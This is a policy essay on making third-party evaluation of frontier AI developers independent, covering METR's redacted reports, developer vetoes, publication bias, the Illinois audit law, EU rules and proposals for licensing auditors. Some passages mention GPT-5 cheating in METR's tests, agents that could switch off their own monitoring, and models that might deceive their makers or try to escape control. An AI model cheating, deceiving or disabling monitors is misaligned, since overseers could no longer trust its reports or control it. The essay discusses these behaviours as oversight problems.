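The statute that governs the Panel gives NASA no right to approve, cut or block the Panel's annual report. The report also goes to Congress, which sets NASA's budget, so an Administrator who disliked it could not keep it from lawmakers.

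NASA employees can still see a draft. The Panel's executive director, who works for NASA, could suggest gentler wording without outsiders knowing. But members often state their main concerns in public before they write the annual report, as they did with Artemis IV in October 2026, so people would question a softer text months later.

NASA answers the Panel's recommendations in writing. In the 1990s, the Panel printed these replies at the back of the following year's report, and more recent reports list the recommendations that remain open. In several reports from the 2010s, the Panel marked its main topics red, yellow or green. Red meant a long-standing concern that NASA had not adequately addressed. NASA can reject a recommendation, but it can't stop the Panel from raising it again the next year.

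AI has no such routine. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, and then report its progress. An evaluator could adopt part of this without anyone's permission by starting each report with the unresolved recommendations from the last one.

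### From approval to veto to redaction

METR has published under several of the rights in the table. In August 2025 it released a report on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR explained in a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had this condition.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of the model cheating. It was able to make these cases public, so the need for OpenAI's approval did not prevent all unflattering findings from being published.

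Lawyers have an obvious reason to check a report for trade secrets. The reason for requiring communications staff to approve an outsider's findings is less clear, since their job is to protect the company's reputation. The developer's security or research staff would be better at spotting secrets and have less interest in the report's tone.

Anthropic had an even stronger right over Jurkovic and colleagues' 2026 review of the misalignment section in its August risk report. It could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method after hearing from Anthropic, but kept all its conclusions.

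This is reassuring about that review, but it doesn't show how often developers use such a veto, because readers see such statements only in reviews that were published. Anthropic could also have vetoed the statement that it had removed nothing.

METR said it expected different terms in future, and by then Anthropic had already announced a new arrangement. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

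OpenAI said it wanted more control over the GPT-5 review because it was revealing more. METR's reviews for Anthropic are a counterexample to the claim that deep access requires a veto. Anthropic could veto the review that METR wrote from a single internal document, but it could only redact non-public information from METR's November work, for which METR had far more access.

METR published its general approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under its transparency terms, METR may disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed. METR said the four companies "had no editorial control" over its earlier Frontier Risk Report. In that report, METR made a similar disclosure, stating that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

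A statement like that can't replace the missing evidence, but it helps readers decide how much to trust the rest of the report. A report deserves more confidence if its author says the cuts were trivial than if the author says they were important, and it deserves the least if the author says nothing about them.

### Publishing both versions

An evaluator can also show readers what changed during the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The original covered the section as METR had received it, and the update took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR advised readers to use the original.

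In the section, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

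A developer deserves credit for fixing its report after criticism. But if METR had published only the updated review, readers might have thought that Anthropic had argued its case well from the start. Publishing both versions takes almost no extra effort, and the developer can hardly object that it reveals secrets, since it has already cleared both.

The evaluator also needs to say whether it checked the developer's own omissions. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this out was appropriate. METR (2026) had gone further in March, when it received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the redactions for the public version in its review. For an earlier report on the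 same risk, Anthropic had sent both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which lets an evaluator see exactly what is being withheld from the public.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest case of a report that kept its verdict intact but included little of the evidence for it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase,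 perhaps 80 per cent.

Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of evidence that Anthropic removed: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is the evidence a reader would most want when judging whether the acceleration will continue.

The public part of the case rests largely on benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. METR chose "about twice" partly because of evidence that the reader can't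 see.

The missing evidence matters more because another expert who saw it might well have reached a different estimate. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to read it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's own team was not unanimous about the central estimate. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

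Redactions also leave readers unsure whether the hidden evidence strengthens or weakens the published case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to make. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published otherwise. His inference is reasonable, since METR relied on the redacted evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

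Anthropic also cancelled a check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did this midway through METR's work on the question, before METR had reached any conclusion that could be redacted. METR disclosed the cancellation to readers. A developer that can cancel a check has less need to redact its findings, so an agreement that limits redactions should also require the report to list any questions the developer withdrew.

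METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that describes redactions as acceptable may therefore have an interest in saying so.

### The same estimate in public and in private

A developer's own report can also give readers the wrong impression. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

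METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was not false, because it was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But most people would take "not yet" to mean that the line was still some way off, when Anthropic privately thought it might have crossed that line. This kind of omission leaves no visible redaction, so an evaluator that checked only whether each redaction was justified would have missed it.

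METR reviewed the section under the same redaction terms as its larger assessment, so Anthropic could have removed the private figures. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the comparison. But METR's correction came in November, so the public had only Anthropic's version for more than two months. Evaluators who see both the private and public versions of a risk report should compare the main claims sentence by sentence and list any that the developer makes more confidently in public.

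### Evidence or a verdict

Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies. She says the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists and publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could make the difficult judgments for themselves.

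She expects several benefits. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from what each publishes. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators were good, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

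The last of these matters most for judging independence. When an evaluator publishes its evidence, readers can check its reasoning for bias. So a developer that wants readers to worry less about its evaluator's personal ties should redact less.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because their time is limited and companies need to protect their intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can, which was not possible with the November assessment.

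In its October announcement, Anthropic gave two examples of evidence to withhold: information that malicious actors could use, and commercially sensitive details about computing and training. The argument for withholding the commercial details is also partly about safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow how fast it makes models more capable. If the details would help other companies speed up, publishing them would work against that aim, regardless of what Anthropic also gained by keeping them secret.

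Anthropic's reason conflicts with Cotra's first benefit, since she wants companies to learn from each other and Anthropic fears that they would. An evaluator can often satisfy both. Details of a monitoring system mostly help other companies to monitor, at least once the developer has fixed any flaws, while details of a training method mostly help them to train. A sensible agreement would favour publishing details about monitoring and allow cuts to those about training. The November assessment was the hardest case because it examined the speed of research itself, so the best evidence of danger also showed how to do research faster.

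On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report or an explanation of each cut, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave a single reason for all the redactions: the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

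Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and complaining that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. His main point is a good one. The need to keep evidence from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that doesn't build AI. A confidential copy could still leak, and a committee would need expert help to understand it, but these are reasons to handle the copy carefully rather than refuse to share it.

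White's letter also shows the weakness of giving one reason for many cuts. The reason may be true of every cut, but a company that had removed nineteen trade secrets and one embarrassing detail could have written the same sentence.

### Limits on cuts

Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the redactions were material to its conclusions. For the definition to limit the developer, the two sides need to agree on the categories of sensitive information before either knows the results. Otherwise, the developer could draft the categories to cover unflattering findings.

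The agreement should also bar the developer from changing or removing the overall conclusion, the severity of each problem, or the evaluator's stated level of confidence. None of these would help a competitor or an attacker much. In the invented sentence about monitoring, the developer could remove the two accounts but not the 30 failures.

Evaluators could replace many sensitive details instead of cutting them. If an exact figure is a trade secret, they can often give a range. A developer might object to publishing that a training method had become 2.3 times as efficient, but would find it harder to explain why competitors shouldn't know that the figure was between 1.5 and 4. A specialist couldn't redo the calculation from a range, but readers could see whether the evidence roughly supported the conclusion.

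Each cut could carry a short label, such as "training method" or "forecast for an unreleased model", and a date on which the evaluator may restore the material. A forecast for a model has little commercial value once the model is on sale. Restoring it then would let outsiders check the evaluator's judgment and help them decide how much to trust its next redacted report.

When the two sides can't agree whether a passage fits a category, they need someone else to decide. Otherwise the developer wins every dispute it cares about, because the evaluator can't publish the passage to show that it was harmless. An outside specialist, bound by the same secrecy, could read both versions and rule within a few days. The developer should not choose this person alone, for the same reasons it should not choose the evaluator alone.

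### Counting the reports that never appeared

Limits on redaction don't help if the developer can block the whole report. If developers commissioned 100 reviews, half of them adverse, and blocked 60 per cent of the adverse ones, the public could read 50 favourable reports and 20 adverse ones. Only 29 per cent of the published reports would be adverse. Even with every published report unaltered, a reader who relied on them would think the industry much safer than the evaluators found it.

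Now suppose that developers had to announce every review before it began. Readers would see 100 announcements and 70 reports, so they would know that 30 reports were missing. They could then work out that the adverse share of all 100 reviews was between 20 per cent, if every missing report was favourable, and 50 per cent, if every one was adverse. Without the announcements, they might assume that the 29 per cent found in the published reports applied to all the reviews.

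Announcing reviews would also make blocking a report less attractive, because readers who notice that a report is missing will tend to suspect the worst. A developer with a mildly critical report would then do better to publish it. Only the harsher reports would stay unpublished, which would make each missing report look more suspicious. This works only if people check whether each announced review leads to a published report. The announcement must also come before the results, since otherwise a developer could announce only the reviews that went well.

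Medical researchers have measured the same effect. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues examined how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 had not been published, and 11 had been published in a way that made the result look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator considered 51 per cent positive.

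The 11 rewritten trials matter as much as the 22 missing ones. Counting announcements and reports would have revealed the missing trials but not the rewritten ones, because those were published. A register of reviews therefore needs to record the question each evaluator set out to answer, so that readers can compare it with the question the report answers.

A developer may reasonably object to announcing a review of a secret model. It could instead register the review with an outside body under a neutral name, and the body could publish the entry after a fixed period. No such register exists for AI evaluations, so outsiders cannot count any silent withdrawals from METR's exercise in early 2026.

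### What the report should state

A reader who has only the published report should be able to find out how much control the developer had over it. METR's redaction summaries are a good start. A fuller statement, on the first page, would cover the following:

- **Who saw the draft.** Name the developer's departments that read it, the dates, and which of the five rights the developer had. "Anthropic reviewed this report" could describe a fact-check or a veto.
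- **What changed.** Give the number of cuts and the category of each, and describe any change of wording that altered the strength of a finding. List any questions that the developer withdrew during the work.
- **Whether the cuts matter.** For each main conclusion, say whether a reader could reach it from the public evidence alone. One sentence for the whole report is too coarse, because the evidence for one conclusion may be complete while the evidence for another is almost all missing.
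- **What remains in dispute.** Print the developer's objections in its own words, with the evaluator's answer. Include disagreements within the evaluator's team, as METR did when it attributed its main estimate to most of its staff rather than all of them.

The evaluator should write this statement, and the developer's rights over the draft should not cover it. If the developer could edit the statement, it could remove the list of cuts, and readers could not tell whether the report had been cut. The two sides can agree on a template before the work starts, so the developer knows the statement won't reveal secrets and has no reason to ask to approve it.

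## Making the terms binding through law and outside oversight

A developer's agreement to fair terms on access, secrecy and publication can expire after a year, and the developer can then decline to sign another without breaking a promise. Breaching the agreement also costs the developer little, because courts usually award a wronged party only the money it lost, and a shut-out evaluator loses at most a fee. The people an unsafe model could harm stand to lose far more, but they did not sign the contract and generally can't sue over it.

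A law can require a developer to undergo review and let officials penalize it for refusing. Few such laws exist for AI, and most of them let the developer choose its own reviewer.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law | Voluntary |
| Who appoints the reviewer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
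| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | Not specified | The developer |
| What independence means | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No financial, operational or management dependence, and conclusions free of the developer's control | The auditor is "independent" and "external" |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, then state officials and the public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, within the developer's report on the model | A committee of the developer's board |

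### The Illinois audit law

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but the audits start a year later.

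From 2028, every "large frontier developer" must hire an auditor each year. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer operations could escape the audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest in the other party", but does not define this. The term can't cover every payment, because the Act lets the developer pay the auditor. If it covers only ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic despite their joint business group. Goodfire could audit OpenAI under that reading, but not Anthropic if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire. The Act has no rule on former employees or job negotiations, although the auditor's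 report must name everyone involved and list any conflicts of interest they have.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read them on site and restrict note-taking.

The weakest provision covers who sees the auditor's report. The auditor gives it to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask to see the report, but the redactions still apply, so they would have to get the full text some other way, perhaps through a lawsuit. NASA's Panel, by contrast, sends its own report to Congress.

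A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006 per cent of that revenue, so embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as checking whether companies comply with their own standards. This limits the audits, since each developer writes its own framework. But the Act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to check compliance with the section that contains this ban. A diligent auditor would therefore compare the developer's public claims with its internal evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" claim.

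Other states have not gone as far. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but NYU Stern says it was dropped in negotiations under heavy industry influence. In September 2026, California created a process for approving evaluators, but it does not require developers to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved organisations.

### Europe's conditions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

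Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed. The second applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while experts are scarce, but a developer could trigger it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, so regulators should ask to see the terms as well as the public call.

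The Code's definition of independence is broader than the Illinois one. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting it, even if neither owned shares in the other. Under the Code, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access after release and promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and publication. Evaluators may have to wait up to 30 business days before publishing.

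The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which takes the choice away from the developer. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the top Illinois penalty.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026. It has a longer record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. That case suggests the Commission will punish companies that keep evidence from outsiders, although public posts are far less sensitive than a developer's training records.

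### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the accord. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text adds that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

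The original accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet its deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and receive no findings for years. The order is also slightly wrong, because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the standards they will check.

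The government has some indirect influence. A task force headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the accord, and one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer would therefore take a legal risk by advertising an independent audit it never commissioned, but it would probably be safe if it commissioned a narrow audit from a friendly firm.

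### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess the largest developers every six months. The other main proposal, the Great American AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the evaluators, but developers would hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

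The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. That protection would stop a developer from threatening to sue over a harsh report, but it would also protect a careless evaluator that passed a dangerous model. If the override covered SB 315, the Illinois audits could end before the first one takes place. Neither outcome looks close, since Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and Trump still opposes federal legislation.

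### Licensing and inspecting the auditors

A law that requires an audit creates work for auditors, including bad ones. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, even though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a licensing rule.

The usual model is American financial auditing. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Firms that audit public companies must register with it. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, choose particular audits, and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. The companies that need audits fund the board through compulsory fees, and the SEC appoints its members.

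In 2023 the board's inspectors concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected, and in 39 per cent the next year. The inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, the auditors were established firms applying detailed standards to a subject much better understood than AI.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could hire specialists and change its methods quickly, but the government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors in either direction would face cooling-off periods. Auditors would attach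 conditions to each finding, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, a finding that a model is safe because a certain monitor watches it would expire if the developer switched off the monitor.

The paper recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance as a baseline for advanced AI generally, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that higher level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation.

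A more radical design comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body that tests whether an AI system meets set requirements. The paper divides control of it among several institutions:

- A designation body licenses organisations for particular kinds of work and inspects a sample of their reports.
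- A separately governed fund collects compulsory fees from companies, then assigns and pays the evaluator.
- An arbitration authority makes binding decisions when a company refuses to hand over evidence.
- A panel of other licensed evaluators re-examines disputed findings, using money that neither the company nor the original evaluator can block.

A company could not choose its evaluator, but could object to one because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill. The evaluator would send its full report to the company and the designation body, and publish a short assurance statement. It could not sell the company advice on fixing the problems it found.

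Kalkar and colleagues cite credit rating agencies as a warning against relying on licensing alone. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could try another. The designation made investors trust the ratings without making the agencies stricter. This history and the experiment in Gujarat, which changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, both favour the more radical design. The design's main drawback is that most of the institutions it needs don't exist. Both papers have authors at organisations that could benefit from more demand for evaluation, so legislators should get cost estimates elsewhere.

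### When the evidence is missing

Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. A developer with ten safeguards might give an evaluator evidence on only seven, of which six pass. If the evaluator reports only passes and failures, the developer can advertise a pass rate of 86 per cent. With the extra category, readers see six passes, one failure and three safeguards that the evaluator could not judge.

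An "insufficient evidence" category doesn't by itself remove the incentive to hide things. A developer that knows a safeguard is broken would still prefer that result to "failed". The law has to set the consequences of each result. If a safeguard must pass before the developer may rely on it, the developer gains nothing by withholding the evidence.

Evaluators should also record why the evidence was insufficient. Sometimes the developer is at fault, for example because it refused to share its monitoring logs. In other cases, nobody knows how to measure what is needed, such as whether a model would deceive its makers. Without this distinction, developers could be punished for the limits of the science, or could use those limits as an excuse for withholding evidence.

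### Inspectors on the premises

Nuclear power and banking regulators go further by stationing government inspectors inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases at least two at each operating nuclear power plant. Its rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. The NRC appoints and pays the inspectors, recovers the cost through fees on the plants' owners, and reassigns them after at most seven years.

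These terms resemble the "employee-like access" that Amodei and Altman promised, but the plant's owner can't end them. An inspector also works for an agency that can shut the plant down, whereas the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can't order the companies to stop anything.

Inspectors who live on site, with secure jobs and full access, can still miss a problem or become too accommodating. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining. The leak had gone on for years while inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC had also let the owner postpone an inspection, and its inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had influenced the decision.

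Bank supervisors failed in a different way at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. They had noticed many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had been too slow to force the bank to act. It found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks.

An AI developer would be easier to monitor than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because inspectors could query its logs from a single office. But the government would need people who understood the logs, and it would have to hire them for far less than the company pays. A mixed arrangement, in which a regulator assigns private evaluators and gives them a legal right to be at the company, might work sooner.

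### Objections to licensed auditors

**Scarce experts.** Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. If the six companies in the accord each had two audits a year, and each audit took 12 people three months, the audits would require roughly 36 person-years annually (6 × 2 × 12 × 0.25), or about as many people as METR employs. The field could probably supply that within a few years, but not by the end of December. The inspectors who check the auditors would have to come from the same pool. This shortage is a good reason to phase the requirements in, starting with the most capable models, rather than to forgo them.

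At $500,000 per person-year, those 36 person-years would cost $18 million, or $3 million per company. Even for a developer just above the Illinois revenue threshold, that is 0.6 per cent of revenue. Cost is a more serious objection to extending such reviews to every business that uses AI for high-risk purposes, as Kalkar and colleagues want.

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired staff from its regulator, the PCAOB, and obtained secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, so that KPMG could review those files first. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI licensing body would also hold secrets, such as which models its inspectors planned to retest, and companies that wanted this information would offer its staff jobs. It would therefore need its own cooling-off rules, and should choose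 what to inspect as late as possible.

**Political pressure.** In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected PCAOB members from dismissal without good cause. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and another left at its request in 2025. A government that wanted its AI companies to win a race could use the same power of dismissal over a licensing body. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that keeping the body outside government may be wiser, but then it would depend more on the industry's cooperation. Splitting appointments between officials of different parties would help in either case, though the parties may all want the country's companies to win.

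Auditors can spend their time confirming that a policy exists and that someone signed it. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation will be reduced to checklists, and suggest testing evaluators with simulated cases hidden in their ordinary work. For AI, the licensing body could arrange with a developer's security chief to disable one monitor in a test system and see whether the auditors notice, which they would not if they had read only the monitoring policy.

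### Unresolved concerns and written answers

An auditor that finds a serious problem needs someone else to report it to if the managers responsible do nothing. US securities law sets out useful steps for an auditor that finds a company has probably broken the law. The auditor first tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows. If the matter is serious enough and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within another business day, whether or not it resigns.

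The sequence works because a failure to respond triggers the next step. The law requires the auditor to take that step, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether to offend its client. AI agreements could use the same mechanism with somewhat longer deadlines. For example, if an evaluator found that agents could switch off their own monitoring, the responsible manager might have three days to fix the problem or restrict the agents, and the board committee might have another week. If neither acted, the evaluator would have to inform a named government body.

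SB 315 has no such sequence. Auditors must describe any material deviations and may recommend improvements, but have no duty to warn the state of an urgent danger. The Act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees but do not clearly extend to the auditor's. The accord's sequence ends with a committee of the company's own board.

An evaluator should usually inform the public last, but it can publish that a concern is overdue without giving the details. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the statement "One critical recommendation has been open for 60 days."

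The law can require a written response to less urgent recommendations. The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, whether the department will adopt each recommendation addressed to it, and must explain any refusal. The Digital Services Act puts a similar duty on large platforms. If a platform's annual audit is less than fully positive, it has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Google and Meta already do this for their platforms, so they would struggle to argue that it is unworkable for AI.

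Companies can answer with empty phrases, so the reply should name the person responsible, her deadline and the evidence that will show the problem is gone. The evaluator, rather than the company, should decide when to mark the problem as closed. At Silicon Valley Bank the warnings were on record, but nobody had imposed consequences serious enough to stop the bank from ignoring them.

### A NASA-style panel for AI

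Congress could create a standing panel on AI safety, with members appointed for fixed terms and a duty to report every year. However, NASA's Panel advises the head of the agency it reviews. An AI panel would advise the head of its parent agency, who would not run any of the companies and so might have no power to follow the advice.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, is a precedent for reviewing private firms. The Panel's duties are worded much like those in a 1957 law on the committee. The NRC appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms, and the committee examines designs from competing reactor companies. It closes its meetings when discussing their trade secrets, but it publishes its conclusions as letters. In 2020 the committee questioned whether cooling water in NuScale's small reactor could lose the boron that helps control the nuclear reaction, and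 NuScale changed the design.

NuScale had a strong reason to respond, because nobody can build a reactor in the United States without the NRC's permission. No US statute requires a licence to release an AI model or use one internally. Without a licensing requirement, or at least a legal right to evidence, an AI panel would depend on invitations from the companies, much as evaluators do now.

If one developer agreed to delay a model for three months on the panel's advice, a rival whose model had the same flaw could overtake it because the panel had not yet reviewed the rival. To prevent this, the panel would have to put the same question to every developer at once and give them all the same deadline. It could do this more easily than an evaluator working under separate contracts, because no company could withdraw. Its conflict rules would also have to cover members' stakes in competitors.

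A part-time panel could not keep up with individual models. NASA's panel meets about four times a year, while Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. Such a panel would be more useful for reviewing the licensed auditors and looking for failures that recur across companies.

The EU's AI Act already provides for a similar body, a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The European Commission selects them, and they can formally alert the AI Office to a serious risk from a particular model. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the company, so these experts have backing that an American panel would lack.

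Even a panel with such backing needs protection from the government it advises. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the reactor committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. A statute for an AI panel should therefore guarantee what the panel needs to be useful: a minimum number of filled seats and meetings, a budget for technical staff and a right to send its reports directly to Congress.
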